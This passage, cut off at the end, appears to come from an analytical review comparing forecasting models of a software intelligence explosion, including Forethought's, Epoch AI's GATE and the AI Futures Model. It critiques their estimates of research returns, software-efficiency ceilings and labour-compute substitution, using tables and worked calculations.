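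Davidson and Houlden note that three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3. Six years of progress would amount to a millionfold increase in effective compute. Using Greenblatt's estimates, they suggest that this could turn 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, into 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. They think AI progress could plausibly be more than ten times faster over a year, but not 30 times faster without a radically new approach to building AI. Thirty years of progress would take about 30 OOMs, almost twice their highest ceiling.

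### Retraining and gradual automation

Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants of the model. The first includes the time needed to train new AI models. Whenever the pace of software progress doubles, training runs have to become half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. If r stayed at 1.2, software would therefore have to double 21 times before its pace doubled, instead of 20. Slowdowns also become gentler, since developers can let training runs take longer again. In this variant, the chance of three years of progress in one year is 57% and the chance of ten years is 19%, almost the same as before.

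The second variant includes AI's help before full automation. AI first makes software progress 10% faster, and this speed-up grows over five years to the value drawn for that simulation. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%, but the chance of ten years rises to 32%.

That result looks odd, because earlier AI should use up some of the easy improvements and leave less room for an explosion. Davidson explained in an online discussion that he had already lowered r and the distance to the ceiling in the main version to account for this. The variant simulates the earlier progress directly, so he removed those adjustments, and removing them had a larger effect than simulating the gradual build-up. With the same settings in both versions, gradual automation would make takeoff slower. Davidson and Houlden say that both variants support their main conclusions, but a 32% probability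 is a weak basis for calling ten years of progress in one year "somewhat unlikely".

Neither variant adds chips during the explosion. Davidson estimated in the same discussion that tripling computing power could make the later part of an explosion two to three times as fast, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. He expected extra chips to have less effect on the total amount of progress, because progress slows fairly quickly once r falls below 1.

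### The comparison with *AI 2027*

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 20% chance that a software intelligence explosion would be faster than the median forecast published with *AI 2027*. That forecast has eight months between the superhuman coder, which they treat as roughly equivalent to ASARA, and the superintelligent AI researcher. To compare the two models, they converted the gap in ability between these two systems into years of progress.

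They did this by ranking researchers, assuming that the best researcher at an AI company ranks about 1,000 times higher in the profession than the median one. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice that gap, or 1,000 times 1,000, which is a millionfold improvement in rank. ASARA matches the company's average researcher, and they rank the best human about 100 times higher than that. Going from ASARA to superintelligence is therefore a 100-millionfold improvement, which Greenblatt's estimates equate to 6 OOMs of effective compute, or six years of progress.

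*AI 2027* therefore fits six years of progress into eight months. It forecasts superintelligence five months later. If that takes another four years' worth of progress, the total is ten years in 13 months. Forethought's own model gives an 18% chance of a similar pace, ten years of progress in one year.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that each step of the conversion is a rough guess. The forecast is also out of date. The AI Futures Project's newer model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least that fast, almost twice Forethought's figure, although the newer model also allows computing power to grow.

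### False precision

One reader objected in the online discussion that a 40-page paper with equations and a Monte Carlo analysis makes guesses look like evidence. The reader asked why the paper estimated that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning might bring a gain of 3 to 30 times, rather than up to 300 or three million. The reader added that casual readers would assume a paper about the size of an explosion contained evidence about what limits that size.

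Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and that most of the paper's length came from estimating its inputs in several ways. He said that writing the assumptions as equations let other people change them and see what happened. He also defended the evidence about limits, arguing that ten OOMs is a very large gain compared with past progress in machine learning and that r could already be below 1 or fall below it along the way. But he accepted that "exactly" in the paper's description of its aim suggested too much precision, and removed it. He also added more warnings about the estimate of the ceiling, whose range he had conceded should be much wider.

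After another commenter questioned the ceiling, he raised the highest estimate of how far software could improve on human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from roughly 15% to about 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The objection is therefore strongest against the paper's estimates of the most extreme outcomes. The three-year result depends little on the ceiling, but it does depend on the initial speed-up, and much of the evidence for that speed-up is guesses by a handful of researchers.

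## Returns to research and the limits of software

Davidson's 2023 model, Epoch AI's *GATE* and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* all set the returns to software research at 1.2 or 1.25. They agree less than it looks, because they measure research in different units and count different improvements as software. *GATE*'s equations actually use a ratio of 0.44. The models also start from different rates of software progress and assume different limits on how far software can improve, and all these settings interact. For example, a closer limit means lower returns by the time AI takes over the research.

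### Five estimates of r

Much of the evidence comes from three researchers at Epoch AI. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Software | Measure of progress | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | Computing time needed for a given playing strength | 0.83 | About 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | Computation needed for training, 2012 to 2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
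| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Experience needed for training, 2015 to 2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Speed, 1997 to 2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Speed, 1998 to 2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The chess interval is converted from the reported standard error of 0.15. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and modern AI systems have little in common with SAT solvers.

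Stockfish is the only one of the five with a detailed history, which includes 255 efficiency measurements and a daily count of tests. For each of the others, the researchers had only an average growth rate for the software, which they compared with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. They started from a wide prior, with a 90% chance that r lay between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on that one observation. A single observation can't show whether the law of motion fits the field. The result also depends on what the prior treats as a normal pace of progress.

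Average growth rates can be misleading, as the chess data show. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of tests grew 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full history. Computer vision has no full history, and its estimate of 1.44 is almost identical to the 1.45 that division gives. Estimated returns may therefore be lower in chess than in computer vision partly because the chess data are better.

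Counting authors may also overstate the growth in research effort. Training efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months, so an r of 1.45 implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months, a rise of nearly 600-fold in ten years. The count covered people who published on both computer vision and deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Some of the growth probably came from vision researchers who switched to deep learning, which did not increase the total number of vision researchers. If research effort grew more slowly than the count, the true r is higher.

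Researchers may also move into a field because it is already advancing quickly, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data and found none they trusted.

Estimating λ and φ separately is even harder. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of the two parameters. In computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. The evidence therefore gives some indication of whether progress would accelerate, but very little of how sharply.

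Epoch AI and Forethought had good reasons for choosing different estimates from this research as their main evidence. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI gave most weight to the chess estimate, which puts r below 1, because chess had the best data. It called the result weak evidence against an explosion. Writing for Forethought, Eth and Davidson gave more weight to the computer vision estimate, which puts r above 1, because computer vision uses deep learning, as today's leading AI systems do. The chess algorithms in the study mostly do not.

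### GATE's return to a dollar

For *GATE*, Epoch AI summarised the same research as showing returns "on the order of 1.25". The median for the five kinds of software is 1.44, and none of them has a value of 1.25. Epoch AI took λ from chess alone, where it is about 0.4, and divided it by 1.25 to get a φ of 0.32. If it had also taken the returns from chess, φ would have been 0.48.

The conversion from labour to dollars then cut λ to 0.14 but left φ unchanged, so the simulation uses a ratio of 0.44. With the conversion factor of 0.35, doubling the research budget buys only about 27% more research labour.

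The two ratios are consistent with each other. Making software 100 times more efficient takes about 40 times as much cumulative research labour at returns of 1.25, and about 37,000 times as much cumulative spending at returns of 0.44. The figures match if each unit of labour becomes more than 900 times as expensive. Labour might become that expensive if a company tried to hire 40 times as many human experts, but such an increase makes little sense for AI researchers, which a company can copy.

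This is why GATE's 0.44 can't be compared directly with Forethought's r of 1.2. Forethought's figure concerns AI labour, which grows automatically as software improves, while GATE's concerns money, which the planner has to divert from other uses. A ratio below 1 in GATE therefore doesn't mean that progress from automated research would gradually slow. If AI labour stayed at a constant price, the conversion factor would rise from 0.35 towards 1, λ would rise towards 0.4 and the ratio would return to 1.25.

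Epoch AI seems to have intended each step but may not have intended the result. In the corresponding calculation for hardware, it describes 0.4 as the value of λ before the adjustment for spending, so it knew that it was dividing the unadjusted figure. That order is sensible because φ measures how much harder software becomes to improve, which doesn't depend on what researchers earn. But the online documentation still lists the returns as 1.25, and when Epoch AI suggests lowering λ to get "more conservative outcomes", it doesn't mention how far the default has already lowered the ratio.

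For hardware, the conversion looks like a mistake. GATE starts from Davidson's estimate of 5.2, which Eth and Davidson describe as the number of times computing power per dollar doubles when cumulative research *spending* doubles. The estimate was therefore already a return to dollars, but Epoch AI treated it as a return to labour and applied the factor of 0.35. This reduced the ratio to 1.8, so GATE's hardware progress responds much less to investment than the evidence behind it implies.

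### Forethought's route from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden started from the computer vision estimate, which they rounded to 1.4, and made five adjustments:

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × about 0.75 | 3 |
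| Researchers can't look for easy gains on ever larger systems | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI research is fully automated | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment depends on Davidson and Houlden's unusual definition of a software doubling, which is any improvement that helps AI research as much as having twice as many copies of the AI. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model with the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimated that this gain was equivalent to 2 doublings in the number of copies, a figure between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity.

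Improvements made after the main training run include fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. The factor of 1.45 is a judgement. Some of these methods let AI think faster, which could matter a great deal, but they may soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

The reduction to 3 is also a judgement. With more chips each year, researchers have been able to run more experiments the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. But Davidson and Houlden thought the most important experiments were about as large as the biggest training runs, and the extra chips haven't allowed more of those, because the biggest runs have grown too.

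The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attributed the difference to discoveries that only work on larger systems, and these discoveries would stop if the number of chips stayed constant. But the studies also covered different periods (2012 to 2022 for Epoch AI and 2012 to 2019 for OpenAI), so hardware growth may not explain the whole difference.

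For the last adjustment, they assumed that r also falls steadily before full automation, as it does afterwards in their model, and that software was 10 OOMs from its ceiling. They expected about 3 OOMs of progress by 2030, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2. Elsewhere they put the ceiling 11 OOMs beyond full automation, or about 14 OOMs from today, which would have given an r of about 1.3 here.

The upward adjustments nearly triple r and the downward ones cut it by about 70%, so the final value is close to the original estimate. Small changes could move it to either side of 1. If Davidson and Houlden had used 1.7 instead of 2 in the first step, the same calculation would have given 1.0. Starting from chess instead of computer vision would have given 0.7. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 covers both cases and is more informative than the median.

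Eth and Davidson had treated the same research more loosely. They added a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. The median rate of improvement was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year, which implies an r of 4. They warned readers to take that figure with "an especially large grain of salt". They also reported unpublished estimates from Epoch AI in which r was at least as high for language models as for computer vision. They thought improvements after training and gains in capability might each double r, and so reached their initial range of 1 to 4.

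Davidson and Houlden checked whether r would still exceed 1 if they counted only gains in how efficiently AI runs, ignoring gains in capability. They again started from 1.4 and lowered it to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency can produce a smaller gain in running efficiency. They then raised it to between 1 and 2 to include methods such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. They concluded that r was still fairly likely to exceed 1.

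That conclusion leaves out the downward adjustments in the main calculation. Applying the same 70% reduction would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. That reduction may be somewhat too large here, since methods such as distillation need fewer big experiments. Even so, Forethought's case for an r above 1 depends heavily on the value of greater capability, which is harder to measure than efficiency.

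### The values in the other two models

Davidson's 2023 estimate of 1.25 predates Epoch AI's study and depends on his cautious assumption about the pace of software progress. If efficiency had doubled every eight months on the same spending, the estimate would have been 4.7. Later measurements support the faster pace, so 1.25 is too low unless spending also grew much faster than he thought.

The AI Futures Model has no single value for r, because it separates research taste, coding labour and experiment compute. At Lifland's median settings, r is 0.79 if only taste improves. If coding labour and experiment compute grow together while taste stays the same, the model's exponents imply an r between 1.6 and 2.1. This range is the fairer comparison with past data, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have both been growing. It falls within Epoch AI's interval for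 computer vision. The model can therefore fit the historical evidence reasonably well and still predict that progress from better taste alone would slow down.

| Model | Return to software research | Research input |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | 1.25 | Spending |
| GATE | 1.25 in the evidence cited, 0.44 in the simulation | Researchers in the evidence, dollars in the simulation |
| Forethought | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | AI labour, with fixed computing power |
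| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | 0.79 | Research taste, with fixed coding labour and computing power |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | 1.6 to 2.1 | Coding labour and experiment compute together, with fixed taste |

### How fast software is improving

The starting rates of software progress look even further apart than the returns to research. GATE starts with software efficiency growing at 70% a year, compounded continuously, so it doubles in a year. Davidson and Houlden assume a doubling every three months, which makes software 16 times better in a year.

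About half of this fourfold difference in speed comes from the definition of software. Davidson and Houlden shortened the doubling time from six months to three based on the same judgement about greater capability that they used to double r. Anyone who rejects that judgement has to change both settings, to a doubling time of six months and an r of about 0.6.

The rest of the difference comes from the choice of data. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train language models to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. GATE's starting rate is within that interval but towards the slow end. It is also slower than the rate of 0.4 OOMs a year (a doubling every nine months) that *GATE* uses to argue for a ceiling.

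Eth and Davidson thought that eight months was too slow because the estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run. One such improvement often helps as much as using five times more training computation, and occasionally as much as using 100 times more. They considered 3.6 months too fast. The price of running a language model of a given quality had halved that often since late 2021, but partly because of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settled on six months, roughly halfway between the two.

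| Estimate or setting | Doubling time | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 assumption | 30 months | 1.3-fold |
| OpenAI, image recognition at a fixed level | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| GATE | 12 months | 2-fold |
| Epoch AI, training of language models | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Eth and Davidson, training and running | 6 months | 4-fold |
| METR's model of February 2026 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |
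| Price of running a language model | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden, in equivalent copies | 3 months | 16-fold |

More recent figures suggest a faster start than GATE's. In late 2025, typical estimates still put the yearly gain in language models' training efficiency at about threefold. Kwa's model for METR used a fivefold gain. He chose this figure as a forecasting assumption rather than measuring it, but it is close to Eth and Davidson's. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress in ways that older estimates miss. GATE's rate now looks too slow by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.5, even on a narrow definition of software.

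The average also hides large differences between tasks. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that training efficiency doubled every four months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, although both were measured over short periods. By contrast, close to half of all families of computer algorithms hardly improved over several decades. Language models fall between these extremes and are probably the best guide to AI that could do research. But most estimates for language models come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so these estimates don't show how fast software would improve with a fixed supply of chips.

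In Forethought's model, the three-month figure matters less than it might seem, because a faster recent pace also raises the baseline for the model's results. The figure still affects how many doublings occur in each year of progress, and so how often the feedback loop can change the speed of progress.

### GATE's arguments for a ceiling

By default, GATE limits software efficiency to 10,000 times its 2025 level, though another part of the paper puts the limit at 100,000 times. Users can set it anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times. Epoch AI gives three arguments for the limit.

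One calculates the least computation that could possibly train an image classifier. Epoch AI cites a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, which implies that a model needs at least n × d parameters to fit n examples smoothly, where d is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Epoch AI set n to 1,000 and d to 40. It assumed that each image could be reduced to 400 pieces of data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece, so the minimum is

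6 × (1,000 × 40) × (1,000 × 400) ≈ 10^11 FLOP

A leading classifier had used 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which leaves room for more than 10 OOMs of improvement.

The calculation's weak point is its use of 1,000 for n, which in the theorem is the number of training examples. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, but its standard training set has about 1.3 million images. Using 1.3 million in both places raises the minimum to about 10^17 FLOP and reduces the possible improvement to 4.4 OOMs. A better algorithm might learn from far fewer images, so the larger estimate of the improvement isn't impossible, but it assumes that one image per category would be enough. Neither calculation shows that any algorithm could reach the minimum, or that the result applies to tasks harder than recognising images.

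Epoch AI's argument from the human brain, which it takes from Davidson's 2023 work, also suggests that software is far from its limit. At roughly 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life, which is 12 OOMs below Davidson's training requirement for AGI. The gap depends on his guess about that requirement, and would be 8 OOMs with the figure of 10^32 in the later update to his model. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before this learning began.

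Epoch AI's remaining argument extrapolates from the past. Algorithms for language and vision improved by about 4 OOMs in the decade after 2014, and Epoch AI thought it more likely than not that they would improve by at least another 4. This supports a median ceiling above the default of 10^4. The other two arguments give 10 and 12 OOMs, so the default is much lower than Epoch AI's own evidence suggests, although the ImageNet argument gives a figure close to the default once its calculation is corrected.

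The low ceiling also fits poorly with GATE's training requirement. Even with the best software GATE allows, training an AI to do every task takes 300 million times as much computation as a human does in their first 30 years. This falls to a million times if developers run the AI with as much computing power as GATE permits. The default settings therefore imply that AI will never learn nearly as efficiently as people. Epoch AI describes the ceiling as a limit for the current deep-learning approach, which makes that implication less strange. But full automation could take decades in the model, and researchers could find another approach in that time.

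In GATE, the ceiling on software efficiency slows progress well before software reaches it. If research spending stays constant, software that has become 100 times more efficient improves at 11% of its starting rate under the default ceiling of 10^4. The figure is 18% with a ceiling of 10^10 and 23% with no ceiling.

### Forethought's arguments for a higher ceiling

Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) after AI can do all AI research. GATE's figure is 4 or 5 OOMs, but it counts from 2025 rather than from full automation. In a version of their model that begins five years before full automation, Davidson and Houlden added 3 OOMs for the progress made in between, which gives a range of 9 to 19 OOMs, still higher than GATE's.

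They divided the distance into two parts. If training the first AI that can do all AI research takes 10^28 FLOP, matching the efficiency of human learning would be an improvement of 4 OOMs. They widened this to between 2 and 6 because both numbers are uncertain. It also assumes that the AI needs no more computation than a person to do the same work once it is trained. The other part is how far AI could surpass human learning:

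| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More training data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the advantages of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
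| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these give 4 to 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top to 10 because some of the gains might overlap.

Several of the arguments are plausible. A human expert in machine learning spends much of life learning things unrelated to it. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each connection between neurons changes in response only to its neighbours, whereas a computer can adjust a whole network at once. Evolution also leaves poor designs in place, such as the nerve that runs down a giraffe's neck and back up. Eth and Davidson add that humans were probably the first species clever enough to do science, so there is no reason to expect the limit to lie only slightly above human ability.

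The largest gain, from more training data, is also the most doubtful. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that language models use computation most efficiently when trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treated the brain's 10^14 connections as parameters and assumed that a person takes in one piece of data a second, or about 10^9 in 30 years. By the Chinchilla standard, the brain has far too little data for its size. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a model with the right balance of data and parameters could match the brain's performance with 4.5 OOMs less computation.

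The same formula implies that this model would have only a few hundred million parameters, fewer than OpenAI's GPT-2 had in 2019. A formula fitted to language models probably can't be reliably extrapolated to something with as many parameters and as little data as the brain. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a different rule. They also interpret the gain as greater ability from the same computation, rather than the same ability from much less. This avoids the oddest implication but still depends on the formula.

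The bottom of their range isn't a very cautious estimate either, because they assume that all seven improvements work and that each brings at least a threefold gain. If only the three improvements to data worked, each at its lowest value, the gain over human learning would be about 2 OOMs instead of 4. Past progress is another reason for doubt, as Davidson and Houlden point out. The largest gain in training efficiency they could find at a fixed level of performance was 2 OOMs in three years, for models as good as GPT-2.

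Their figure for the distance to human learning could be too low, however. If GATE's training requirement were right, the first AI able to do every task would take far more than 10^28 FLOP to train, and would have to improve much more to learn as efficiently as a person. GATE's high requirement is a reason to expect a higher ceiling on software progress, although its default ceiling is lower.

The ceiling can also reverse Forethought's conclusion about r. Davidson and Houlden had an r of 1.7 before the last of their five adjustments, and expected 3 OOMs of progress before full automation. If the ceiling were only 5 OOMs away, as in the higher of GATE's two figures, r would fall to about 0.7 by full automation, and progress would slow from then on. If the ceiling were 4 OOMs away, r would fall to about 0.4.

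## Whether AI research labour can replace computing power

Improving software takes ideas and experiments, and experiments need chips. A company that has automated its research could have millions of AI researchers but hardly more chips than before. How much these researchers would speed up progress depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. The substitution parameter ρ represents this in takeoff models, but ρ also appears for other pairs of inputs, so the values are easy to mix up.

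### What ρ refers to in each model

In *GATE*, ρ sets how easily labour on one task in the economy can replace labour on another. The model has no experiment compute, so its default of −0.65 does not measure how much research depends on chips. Davidson's −0.5 also applies to substitution between tasks, and his software research function has a separate parameter for substitution between research labour and experiment compute. The AI Futures Model has one value for substitution between coding tasks and another for substitution between coding labour and experiment compute. Davidson's Forethought article, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrates the bottleneck argument with a value of −0.2.

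| Model | Inputs | ρ | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | Labour on different tasks across the economy | −0.65 | 0.61 |
| Davidson (2023) | Labour on different cognitive tasks | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| AI Futures Model | Labour on different coding tasks | −2 | 0.33 |
| AI Futures Model | Coding labour and experiment compute | −0.155 | 0.87 |
| Davidson's bottleneck example | Research labour and experiment compute | −0.2 | 0.83 |
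| Davidson and Houlden | Research labour and experiment compute | 0 | 1 |
| METR's model of February 2026 | Research labour and computing power | 0 | 1 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model published in October 2026, has an elasticity of substitution below 1, but it is between research tasks, not between research labour and computing power. The paper leaves experiment compute to future research.

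### The limit with a fixed supply of chips

Suppose that a CES function combines experiment compute C and research labour L into research input I:

I = (s · C^ρ + (1 − s) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs equal 1 before automation, and s is the weight on compute. AI then supplies more and more labour (L) while compute (C) stays at 1. If ρ is below 0, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and I approaches s^(1/ρ). With equal weights (s = 0.5), the limit is 0.5^(−2) = 4 at ρ = −0.5, and 0.5^(−5) = 32 at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0 the function becomes C^0.5 · L^0.5, which grows without limit as L increases.

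| Increase in research labour | Research input at ρ = −0.5 | Research input at ρ = −0.2 | Research input at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | No limit |

The three columns are similar for a tenfold increase in labour. These values of ρ are therefore hard to distinguish using data from companies that have made only modest changes to their mix of staff and chips, even though the values lead to very different predictions for an explosion.

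The limit also depends on the weight s, which is the share of its research budget that a company spends on compute if it divides the budget efficiently. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, guessed that this share was between 59% and 75% at frontier AI companies. At two thirds, the limit falls from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2, and from 4 to 2.25 for ρ = −0.5.

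These limits apply to research input, not the speed of software progress. Forethought treats the two as equal when it calculates that, for ρ = −0.2, the limit is about 30 times the current pace. But in the law of motion, research input is raised to the power λ. At λ = 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research input makes progress 8 times as fast, and a fourfold rise makes it 2.3 times as fast.

Progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, because the growth rate contains S^(−φ). A value of φ = 0.25 matches Davidson and Houlden's medians. At that value, with unlimited labour from the first day, progress would return to its old pace once software had improved about 4,000-fold at ρ = −0.2, or 28-fold at ρ = −0.5. Software would then keep improving, but more slowly. The maximum research input a company could reach is proportional to its experiment compute. In the AI Futures Model, this limit does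 not apply to research taste.

Davidson and Houlden's central result in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* depends heavily on their assumption that ρ = 0, which they call important. At their median settings r is 1.2, so progress accelerates after full automation. Suppose their weight of 0.5 describes research before AI multiplies the labour by 900. At ρ = −0.2, the extra labour would raise research input about 10-fold instead of 30-fold. After that, each further 1% of labour would add only 0.2% to research input instead of 0.5%, which brings r down to about 0.5. Progress would jump and then immediately start to slow, though it would stay above its old pace for about three OOMs. Any ρ below roughly −0.05 would push r below 1.

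### The case for a compute bottleneck

Epoch AI argues, in a passage Forethought quotes, that if labour and compute are complements, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". Researchers can always think of more ideas, but they need compute to find out which ones work. How many orders of magnitude of progress can happen before the bottleneck stops the acceleration depends on how strongly labour and compute complement each other.

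*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* reports that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two Epoch AI researchers, doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. They also expect AI to add more to economic growth by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy than by doing research, according to *Will Explosive Growth Stem Primarily from AI R&D?*.

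If AI research resembles the rest of the economy, one OOM is a reasonable estimate of how much software improves before the fast period ends. The published elasticities behind GATE's default correspond to an average ρ of about −0.7. With that ρ, equal weights, λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.25, progress returns to its old pace after software improves 11-fold, or about one OOM. But the result varies widely across the published range, from a fourfold improvement at ρ = −1.22 to almost five OOMs at ρ = −0.15.

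Ho and Whitfill also point out that, under the standard law of motion, a company with infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once. Real researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has suggested a different equation, in which a CES function combines research input with the existing level of software. If ρ is below 0, there is a limit to how much a sudden, large increase in research can speed up progress. ρ has yet another meaning in this equation, and Ho and Whitfill concede that the equation's parameters are harder to estimate.

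### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks abundant AI labour could get more out of the same chips. AI systems could think longer about which experiments to run, design them better and learn more from each one. Learning three times as much from every experiment would have the same effect as tripling experiment compute, so it would triple the limit on research input. Surveys of AI researchers suggest large gains of this kind, but they measure how much extra labour or compute would help from today's starting point, and they provide little evidence about ρ.

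AI could also run smaller experiments. If researchers could predict how a method will perform in a frontier training run by testing it at a thousandth of the size, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include such a factor in their equations and point out that a constant factor does not change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the limit set by computing power once, and additional labour eventually reaches the new limit. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

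Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, see evidence on both sides of whether AI research labour can replace computing power. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and more research might improve these predictions. But as the largest runs keep growing, small experiments may reveal little about what works at that scale.

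Better software could also reduce the computation needed for each experiment. If this fell as quickly as the computation needed to run AI researchers, effective labour and effective compute would both grow in proportion to S. Research input would then also grow in proportion to S, whatever the value of ρ, and progress would accelerate whenever λ was greater than φ. This may be the best answer to the bottleneck argument, but it depends on researchers continuing to test ideas at the same effective scale. If they use each efficiency gain to train a model with more effective compute, and then need to test ideas at that larger scale, they can run no more frontier experiments than before. The two kinds of efficiency could also improve at different rates, since experiments consist largely of training, while AI researchers run on models that are already trained.

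Davidson also argues that economists' estimates may not apply to AI research. Much of the evidence on labour and capital comes from manufacturing, where a worker without a machine can do little. An AI researcher without enough chips for one project could work on another that needs fewer. The changes economists observe are also far smaller than a 900-fold increase in labour with no new equipment. Both points are good reasons to distrust a value like −0.7, but they are not evidence for 0. Davidson and Houlden's own function has the same extrapolation problem, as it does not allow for a bottleneck that appears only at extreme ratios of labour to compute.

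### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu produced what they describe as a first estimate for frontier AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. The sample has 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the periods they list for the four companies add up to 25 years.

Their method infers substitutability from how companies respond to prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will choose its mix of compute C and staff L according to this rule:

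ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage, p is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 0.5, the company uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and compute takes a smaller share of its spending. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much, and compute takes a larger share. The change in compute's share therefore shows whether the inputs are substitutes (σ above 1) or complements (σ below 1).

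Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, in two ways. When they measured compute in FLOP, the estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 including their uncertainty about the data. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and a limited supply of chips would not prevent an explosion. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 including data uncertainty. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Software could then improve explosively only if φ were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

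The two versions conflict because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price per FLOP, which fell sharply relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if compute could replace labour. The other uses the price of a frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because the largest models grew so quickly, even though each FLOP cost less. Spending a growing share on something whose price was rising suggests that companies could not replace it with labour.

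Whitfill and Wu had to guess much of the data. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and salary websites. Their estimates of research compute are the weakest. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

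The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the frontier-experiments estimate most, because it means the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes. One of the two inputs is therefore constant by assumption, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the result badly wrong. The estimate then depends entirely on changes in the other input, staff numbers. If staff numbers had no relation to prices once training compute was taken into account, the regression would give a σ of exactly zero, which Whitfill and Wu interpret as perfect complementarity. An estimate of −0.10 is therefore weak evidence that a limited supply of chips would stop an intelligence explosion.

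The FLOP version has better data but is less stable than it looks:
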